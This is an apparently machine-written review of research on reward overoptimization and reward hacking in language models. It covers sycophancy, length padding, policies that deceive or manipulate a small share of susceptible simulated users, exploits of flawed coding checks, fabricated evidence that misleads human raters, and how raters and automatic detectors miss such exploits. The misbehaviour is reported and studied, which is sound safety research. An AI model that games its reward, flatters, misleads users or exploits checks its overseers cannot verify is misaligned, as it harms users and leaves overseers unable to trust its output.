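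Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly it erodes, and both values differ between the two methods. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) The gold score peaks where the derivative is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Optimizing past that point lowers the score. If the curves continue to hold, the score returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n, and at e², or about 7.4, times for reinforcement learning.

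Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a smaller β, while α hardly changed. A smaller β can move the peak a long way because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β. Increasing this ratio from 2.5 to 3, for example, moves the peak from about 20 nats to about 55.

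Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved without improving the answers at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

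The best-of-n results are especially relevant to plausible exploits because the reference model writes every answer without further training. Gold scores rose and then fell there too, so overoptimization doesn't require text that only a heavily altered policy would write. The winning answers were probably mostly fluent, at least at moderate n, but Gao and colleagues measured scores and did not classify the errors.

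Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain in gold reward scales as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

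where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. More data therefore justifies more optimization, but only logarithmically. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about a quarter. The measured peaks fit this square-root-of-log curve closely, and the pattern survived when the researchers added noise that flipped a third of the labels. They left a test with human preferences to future work.

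Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference methods train a language model on the preference pairs themselves, replacing a reward model's score with β log(π/π_ref), a term from the formula for the best policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on the Reddit summaries, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of the KL constraint. As the gold standard, they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the human ones.

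Win rates again rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit them well. Many runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest and relied most on length. Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length, which changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not stop the decline. The methods evidently exploited something besides length, but win rates can't be used to identify it.

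### Gains that came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined one plausible exploit, making answers longer. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human judgments of long answers to questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and machine-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). To isolate the effect of length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. Any gain that came only from moving to longer bins was due to length.

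| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the untrained model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the untrained model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

In the experiment in the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded the policy for approaching a target length, regardless of content. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, rated the resulting answers about as highly as those from ordinary training.

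Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these annotators may themselves favour long answers. But the annotators can't be judging by length alone, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer text than training on length did, yet won only 48% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training also lowered its win rate, from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. If so, the penalty improved the answers, but it also made a reward that ignored quality look good.

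Tripling the KL penalty in ordinary training shortened the WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120. The reward gain was smaller, but length still accounted for about 85% of it, as expected from the KL penalty's formula for a feature that ordinary answers already have. The problem came from the reward model, whose scores on WebGPT had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance.

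Longer answers can be better. In the summarization experiment, controlling for length reduced labelers' preference for the best model's summaries by about 5 percentage points, but it was still about 65%. The length results show that a reward can rise for reasons unrelated to its purpose while the text stays readable, though some of the added sentences may have been useful.

Later work has found the same tendency under other training methods. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), answers approached the maximum length under standard reinforcement learning and under one method that combined several reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that answers grew longer under rubrics, which are checklists that a language model uses to grade answers. In the rubrics it cites, criteria that reward including something carried 90.2%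 of the weight, and longer answers tended to satisfy more of these criteria.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that existing corrections for length often go too far and hurt performance. It proposes the narrower goal that extra words alone should never make a reward model score a wrong answer above a right one. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that suppressing one bias can redirect training toward others, such as overconfidence or agreement with the user. An overseer who watches only length would see that change as success.

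### Convincing agreement with mistaken users

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) first measured sycophancy in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether human feedback encouraged this, they had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data by 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each answer was. They fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

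In the most direct test, Sharma and colleagues sorted 266 common misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated them to be true. For each one, they prompted a language model to agree convincingly with the user, generated 4,096 answers and kept the one with the highest reward. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored this sycophantic answer above a short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a longer correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

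Five crowd-workers without internet access also compared each sycophantic answer with the longer correction. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder, so fresh labels would probably help most on the easier questions. These workers had not written the prompts, so the result does not test the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people are more biased when they rate answers to their own questions.

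Sharma and colleagues then used the reward model to choose among 4,096 answers from the model they had prompted to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, it chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A judge that always chose a truthful answer when one existed would have chosen a sycophantic one about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

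Even so, stronger optimization did not always increase sycophancy. When the researchers sampled up to 32 answers from a model without the sycophantic prompt, selecting by reward reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when it began. The experiment with misconceptions therefore shows what the reward model would accept from a persuasive writer, not what training would produce.

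Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the origin of sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, taken from different stages of training. Dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from models that had learned only to continue text, but appeared in every later version. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later versions abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Later training therefore clearly contributes to this kind of sycophancy. But that training includes imitation of sample answers as well as optimization for human preferences, so the finding doesn't show that the reward alone is responsible.

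Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy does not measure how people perceive the answers. Sharma and colleagues partly meet this objection by showing which answers crowd-workers chose, but not whether the workers who picked a sycophantic answer believed it, liked its tone or guessed.

### Harm aimed at a few users

A policy can also behave normally with nearly everyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training, on approval from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the policy held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and training made well-rated behaviour more likely and badly rated behaviour less likely.

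The conversations covered four situations. In the first, users talked about personal problems as they might with a therapist. In the second, they asked for help with a booking that failed because of an error they couldn't see. In the third, they asked for advice on whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth, they wanted to discuss politics. Within a few rounds, the policy learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement, to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and to leave out the risks when users asked for advice. It already tended to agree with users about politics, and this tendency became more extreme.

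At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only some users reward it. Background information hinted at which kind each user was, for instance by describing them as gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

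A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations from that policy would find about two susceptible users on average, and would have a 13% chance of finding none. Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were even less useful for detecting the problem. With 2% susceptible users, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's, and they often barely changed even when every user in training was susceptible.

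The therapy answers were not very plausible. Williams and colleagues say that any outside judge could see the problem in an answer that encourages drug use. This exploit was hard to catch because it was rare, like a nonsense string that appears once in 1,000 answers. The booking and advice conversations contained subtler exploits, which a language model judging the conversations often failed to recognize.

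The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing existing safety data into the training data. This improved the benchmark scores but had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped. In the booking task, however, the policy stopped lying about successful bookings and began to steer users away from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. Users would probably have discovered the false bookings eventually, but they might never notice that they were being steered.

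Harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But the experiment included no real users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The experiment shows that training can find and exploit a small group of susceptible users if such a group exists and the policy can identify its members. It is still unclear how many real users would reward harmful advice.

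### Training that hardly found the exploits

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a contrary result. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, built about 750 coding problems whose automatic checks contained deliberate flaws of 26 kinds. Some flaws were trivial, such as accepting any program that included a particular comment. Others required the program to tamper with the data used to check it. Hints in the problem descriptions made it possible to deduce the flaws. Each problem also had a check without the flaw, so the difference between the two scores measured hacking.

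The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. In one typical run, the gap between the two scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even that gap overstated the amount of exploitation, because many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed check missed.

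EleutherAI next trained models on worked examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen exploited less than 5% because it seldom tried to find flaws, though it was able to.

This fits the results of Lyu and colleagues on rarely triggered flaws. It also counts against the claim that optimization finds every flaw, at least for models and training runs of this size. However, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) report anecdotally in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning, its agents discovered more complex exploits that were harder to detect.

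### What the gold standard cannot show

An experiment of this kind can't reveal exploits that its gold standard also overrates. Suppose training raises the average proxy reward by 1 point: 0.2 from better answers, 0.5 from errors that only the proxy makes, and 0.3 from flattery that the gold standard also overrates. The gold score then rises by 0.5, and the researchers count the flattery as an improvement. If true quality had instead fallen by 0.2, the gold score would still have risen by 0.1.

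Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Their gold model had learned from human labelers, so if those labelers liked flattery, an answer that exploited this would have counted as good. Lambert reproduces a related experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split one set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each. Gains in one model's score eventually stopped carrying over to the other's. This exposes errors due to limited data, but not errors due to the labelers' tastes, which both halves share.

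A judge from the same model family as the proxy may share still more of its errors. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which measures how much of a policy's reward a gold model fails to confirm, cites earlier findings that reward models with the same pretraining make correlated mistakes. In its own experiments with a proxy built on Qwen, lists accounted for the largest part of the unconfirmed reward, a bias the gold model could reveal because it did not fully share it.

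Several recent experiments use stronger and more varied judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to grade each answer, and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. The panel members matched human experts about as well as the experts matched one another. But the panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so it could catch answers that had fooled that judge but not ones that exploited omissions in the rubric.

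*Rubric Dropout* (2026) defends imperfect gold standards because a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by a constant. Such a bias cannot make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises, so divergence between the two curves is good evidence of hacking. A lack of divergence is much weaker evidence that no hacking occurred, because a judge's bias toward flattery is not fixed. It inflates the gold score more as flattery spreads, which can hide the exploit.

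| Experiment | Gold standard | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Trained labelers | Errors that labelers overlook |
| Gao and colleagues | A larger reward model | Tastes that it shares with the proxy |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4 | Anything that GPT-4 overrates |
| Singhal and colleagues | Simulated annotators | Padding that the annotators like |
| Sharma and colleagues | A list of known misconceptions | Flattery that contains no false claim |
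| Williams and colleagues | Measures of the harms they expected | Harms they did not expect |
| EleutherAI | A secure check for each program | Poor code that passes the secure check |

The gold standards in the last three rows relied on researchers knowing in advance which beliefs were false, which conversations were risky or which checks were flawed, rather than on a general sense of which answer was better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the same approach to what it calls "elusive semantic exploits", such as sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity. It adds biases to a judge and observes how training exploits them. This makes plausible exploits measurable, but only for the biases that researchers thought to add.

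## Experiments on whether people notice the errors

Most of the training experiments used a reward model or a language model as the judge, so they don't show whether a person reading the answers would notice anything wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which appeared at ICLR in 2025. They trained models on tasks with known right answers, then paid people to judge outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. A later re-examination found serious problems in one half of the study.

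### Wrong answers before and after training

One task was reading comprehension, with questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four answer choices for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The other task was programming, with problems from the APPS dataset. The model had to write a program for each problem, which counted as correct only if it passed every test, 34 on average.

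For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a task-specific reward model and another against a general one. The task-specific model learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages. The general model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one.

For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated human checking with a rule. In a pilot study, evaluators typically tried two or three simple tests on each program. The rule therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Its results correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. True correctness correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

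Each policy had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had dismissed applicants who did careless work in a trial round. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had written an output.

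| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs that evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted as right | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The last row includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Acceptance of these wrong outputs rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward, 23.5 with the general reward and 18.3 in programming. With the task-specific reward, evaluators became less accurate than chance.

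The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three settings, so a few gullible people can't explain these results. The evaluators also didn't try less hard on the trained model's outputs. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for answers from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. However, the programming result comes from only ten people and barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

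### What the accepted answers looked like

One reading question was about what redirecting funds would do for open-access journals, which are free to read. Both the original and the trained model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The original model gave a loose argument about savings and submissions. The trained model invented quotations from economic studies, with figures such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. An evaluator agreed with the trained model because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The figures were about national economies, so even if real they would not have shown that publishers gain.

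The original model invented evidence too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. It sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained model argued more consistently for a single answer. It sometimes quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, and these could mislead even an evaluator who checked the quotation.

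In programming, the trained model's code passed the evaluators' tests but was harder to read. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the full set of tests and the trained model's program passed 32.6%. Reading the original model's program, evaluators spotted a missing condition because the code was clearly structured. They struggled to follow the tangled logic of the trained model's program, so they wrote three tests and accepted the program when it passed them all.

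In its incorrect programs, the trained model used fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. It also made fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. A human-plausible exploit can therefore be unpleasant to read, as long as it passes the checks that reviewers actually make.

Both outputs in these comparisons were wrong, and the evaluators had the same time and tools for each, so the comparisons come closer than most experiments to isolating the effect of a more convincing presentation. But Wen and colleagues did not include truly degenerate outputs, so the study doesn't measure how much harder a plausible error is to catch than gibberish.

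### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the reading experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025). They had planned to build on the experiment and began by reproducing its training result with the general reward model. The reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even before reinforcement learning, the published model chose B for 88.5% of questions.

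The researchers traced this behaviour to missing information. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 88.6% of the shortened training passages and 86.4% of the shortened validation passages as lacking enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the two choices and the policy's argument, but none of the story, so it couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one.

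In most cases, then, the policy could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not have recognized it, but training could still make the arguments sound better. The human evaluators had the whole passage but only three minutes, and a 5,000-token text takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. The original base model, Llama 2, could not hold the longest stories, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts to have the policy reason before it answered and to tell the reward model to distrust any quotation that a program had not matched to the story. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the hacking disappeared.

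Because several things had changed at once, the researchers ran an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one change to find out its effect. They kept the new model and prompts but went back to shorter passages from the policy and hid the story from the reward model.

| Setup | Access to the story | Model and prompts | Accuracy on the two-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened for the policy, hidden from the reward model | Original | About 52% before training, 50% after |
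| Corrected | Full story for both | New | 49% before training, 72% after |
| Ablation | Shortened for the policy, hidden from the reward model | New | Little better than chance after training |

The ablation shows that access to the story produced nearly all the gain in accuracy, but not that the missing story caused the hacking. Chandna and colleagues count a run as hacking when the reward rises and accuracy falls. By that definition, the hacking had already disappeared in the ablation, even though the policy and the reward model had as little information as in the original. The new base model or the new prompts must have made a difference, but the researchers did not test the two separately. In their summary, they nevertheless attribute the hacking entirely to the missing information, which is a stronger claim than their ablation supports.

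Their definition also leaves out how often people accept a wrong answer, which is mainly what Wen and colleagues were trying to measure. A policy could stay at 50% accuracy while its wrong arguments became much more convincing. Only a new study with human evaluators could rule this out, and the re-examination did not include one. Even the corrected policy was wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody has measured how persuasive those wrong answers were.

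The re-examination was also limited because Chandna and colleagues retrained the model in only one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward. They explain that each run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days and that they had a small academic budget. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same flaw, because it was also never given the story.

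For programming, they inspected the code and data but did not repeat the training. They found that about 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the policy's input limit, so the end was cut off. The policy's programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect in programming.

### The original authors' reply

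Wen and colleagues replied that the weak supervision was intentional. They argued that raters with limited time can't check every answer against a long document, and that a reward model without the document simulates that situation. They also said that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts and have to shorten them. They had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They described the experiment as a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers deliberately build with a flaw to study it.

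A commenter in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online discussion of the re-examination, objected that the original paper had presented its setup as natural. The objection is fair, because the paper contrasted its "standard, innocuous practices" with studies that used rewards designed to be hacked. Chandna and colleagues say the paper did not mention the shortened passages or the missing story. They add that earlier experiments which hid the story from human judges gave them other help, such as verified quotations or an opposing argument.

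The reply defends the use of a hurried judge more convincingly than it defends withholding the document from the policy. Some raters are hurried, and a reward model trained on their choices could well reward arguments that they had no time to check. But a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document would normally let the model read it. Without the document, the policy could not honestly earn more reward on most questions, so the experiment probably exaggerates how strongly ordinary training favours persuasion over accuracy.

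After the model was trained, people with three minutes and access to the passage accepted more wrong answers. The re-examination leaves that result intact but raises doubt about how often normal training would produce such a model.

In a control experiment in the original study, Wen and colleagues trained policies on a reward for true correctness. These policies became more accurate, and the rate at which evaluators accepted their wrong outputs rose much less. On the reading task, their explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". Together with the corrected runs, this suggests that the original result depends on a judge who cannot check the answer. A policy gains less reward from being persuasive when the reward closely follows correctness.

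The programming result is more convincing, since the policy could read most of the problems in full. But it depends on the same condition, because the reward checked only two easy tests. The researchers chose the two-test rule because evaluators check programs in much the same way, so a program that exploited the rule was likely to get past the evaluators too. The experiment illustrates the theoretical argument about shared errors by showing what happens when a reward and its reviewers have the same weakness, but it doesn't show how often this occurs.

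### Tone, length and unnoticed errors

How often ordinary training meets that condition depends on how well people check fluent text. Several studies have measured this on outputs that no one had optimized to fool the evaluators, so their results describe the starting point from which an exploit could develop.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid crowd-workers to look for particular kinds of error in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by several language models. They included some answers to different prompts as an attention check. Workers who rated overall quality scored these mismatched answers below the proper ones more than 97% of the time. People are evidently very good at noticing when an answer has nothing to do with the question, even if it is well written.

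The workers were worse at noticing false statements. Hosking and colleagues carefully labelled 300 examples for each type of error and compared their labels with the workers'. The workers reported too few factual errors and too few misrepresentations of the request. To test the effect of tone, the researchers had given the models hidden instructions to sound either assertive or cautious. Workers missed more errors in the assertive answers and fewer in the cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers did. The researchers' labels showed fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

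The workers' overall ratings had a similar weakness. A refusal lowered an answer's overall score far more than a factual error did, so a reward model trained on such scores would penalize refusals more than factual errors. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, though this may be partly because better answers deserve a more confident tone. The models in this study are now old, and the researchers admit that their labels were not strictly unbiased. That bias would affect the comparison between tones less than the absolute error rates.

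*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a small study of length, the other familiar way to make an answer seem better. The researchers showed 24 professionals from fields such as finance and healthcare 15 answers that GPT-5 had written to critical-thinking questions. In seven of the answers, they had changed the final conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could have caught the errors by noticing that the conclusion did not follow.

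Participants recognized correct answers as correct 71% to 81% of the time, depending on length. They rejected only 25% of short wrong answers, 54% of medium-length ones and 31% of long ones. If they had guessed at random, they would have rejected about half. The general tendency to accept wrong answers is much clearer than the effect of length. There were only seven wrong answers, two or three of each length, so the particular questions may account for the differences between lengths. The ranges of uncertainty also overlap.

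### What time, expertise and tools change

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed the programs to find them. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and typically had five years of experience with Python. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they took about fifty minutes per example, while Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators had ten minutes.

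Two AI critics found many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. One was ordinary ChatGPT instructed to criticize the code, and the other was CriticGPT, a version OpenAI had trained for the purpose. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the reviewers' poor results, in order of importance: they made fewer comments, they sometimes did not know the relevant software library, and some of the bugs were hard to see. The contractors who planted the bugs had tried to choose ones that a critic would sometimes miss, so the test was not easy for the critics either. People found the planted bugs less often than the natural errors in the study, but an earlier reviewer had already caught those natural errors.

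The same researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, they showed its criticism to another contractor. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without the critic, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and these probably contained more errors. Still, both figures show that some answers with serious faults had entered the training data with the highest rating.

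CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than human reviewers did. Reviewers who started from its comments and could edit or delete them wrote more thorough criticism than reviewers working alone, and they invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did by itself.

Expert reviewers can miss errors outside programming too. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings for teaching videos, researchers planted mistakes in some of the ratings and had experts check them. The experts caught 44% of the mistakes and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger mistakes more often, noticing 29% of those that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Experts who disagreed with an AI rating often left their own rating unchanged.

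*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, measured how practice and several kinds of help affect people's fact-checking. Online workers with web search checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and judged 75.1% of them correctly. In a later round, workers from the same pool who had practised the task judged 82.7% correctly. Practice seems to have removed nearly a third of their errors, though other differences between the rounds may have contributed.

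Combining several people's ratings helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. In the first round, each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority verdict was wrong for 19.4% of sentences. If five people each made independent errors a quarter of the time, their majority would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The workers evidently tended to misjudge the same sentences.

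Jain and colleagues also tested an AI assistant on the 280 sentences it was least confident about. Workers were right about 69.3% of these sentences without help, and 73.3% when they could see the web pages and quotations the assistant had found but not its opinion. When the assistant also showed its reasoning and verdict, workers did better if the verdict was right and worse if it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. After workers had practiced, the quotations no longer helped, and a display that included the assistant's verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

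*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a more favourable result for explanations, using a different task. People answered questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Explanations by a language model worked better than the other forms of support. People who saw them agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers but recovered from only 47.5% of its wrong ones, which was still the best recovery rate in the experiment.

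This result may differ from DeepMind's because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument, whereas checking a factual claim requires outside evidence. But the professionals in Friedman and colleagues' study also had everything they needed on the page, and most still accepted many of the wrong conclusions, so an explanation probably helps only when people work through it.

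None of these experiments gave people different amounts of time to review the same optimized outputs, so the effect of time alone is uncertain. Hosking and colleagues come closest, since they carefully labeled the same answers as the workers, but they also differed from the workers in expertise and motivation.

The best results in the DeepMind study came from dividing the work between an AI rater and people. The AI rater alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged the sentences the AI was least confident about, and to 91.3% when those people could also see its evidence. This arrangement relies on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues found that its confidence was fairly reliable on ordinary Gemini answers, but they did not train a policy against the combined system. Such training could favour errors that the AI rater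 confidently accepts, which no person would then review.

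## Tests of automatic detectors on known exploits

The AI rater in the DeepMind study checked facts, but other automatic detectors look for reward hacking itself. Some check for broken or repetitive text. Others are language models that read a transcript, the record of a task and what the model did, and judge whether the model cheated. A third kind ignores the text and looks for unusual patterns inside the reward model.

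If plausible exploits are harder to catch, detectors should do worse on them. Yet in a large recent benchmark, the better detectors scored almost as well on padded text as on outright tampering. This result may count against the claim, depending on what information the detectors had and how the exploits got into the benchmark.

### Broken tokens and stock phrases

For *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, researchers at FAR AI used GPT-4o to check batches of answers from Llama and Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning for broken tokens and templated style. GPT-4o found few broken tokens in the Llama models' answers, but many answers opened with "Certainly" or closed by offering more information. The smallest Qwen model, with 600 million parameters, began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", then "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", before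 changing direction with "However". The researchers suggest that the model had learned phrasing that earned a high reward whatever the content. Many of these answers were truthful, so the template pointed to a shortcut but didn't show which answers were bad.

GPT-4o could spot these habits because it read the answers in batches, whereas a single answer that opens with "Certainly" looks normal. Training kept the policies close to their reference models, with a KL divergence of about 0.15, so in theory there should be little gibberish. Harder training might have produced more of it.

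### Language models that judge transcripts

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined examples from eleven public datasets and tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 items from six of those datasets. Each item contained a task and one response, and about half the responses were hacks. The detector received the transcript without its source or label and estimated the probability that a user would want it flagged as a reward hack. Running one detector over the whole set cost less than $5.

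The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean response. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached 0.962.

Quan and colleagues also measured accuracy when a detector flagged every response it rated at 50% or more. *Reward tampering* means rewriting the code that computes the reward. *Style gaming* means padding an answer with features a metric counts. *Evaluation gaming* means passing a check without a real solution, for example by copying the expected outputs into a program.

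| Detector | Accuracy on reward tampering | Accuracy on style gaming | Accuracy on evaluation gaming | Clean responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 99.1% | 95.3% | 90.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 99.7% | 94.7% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | 91.3% | 86.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 98.2% | 90.8% | 78.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.8% | 66.2% | 85.6% | 35.3% |

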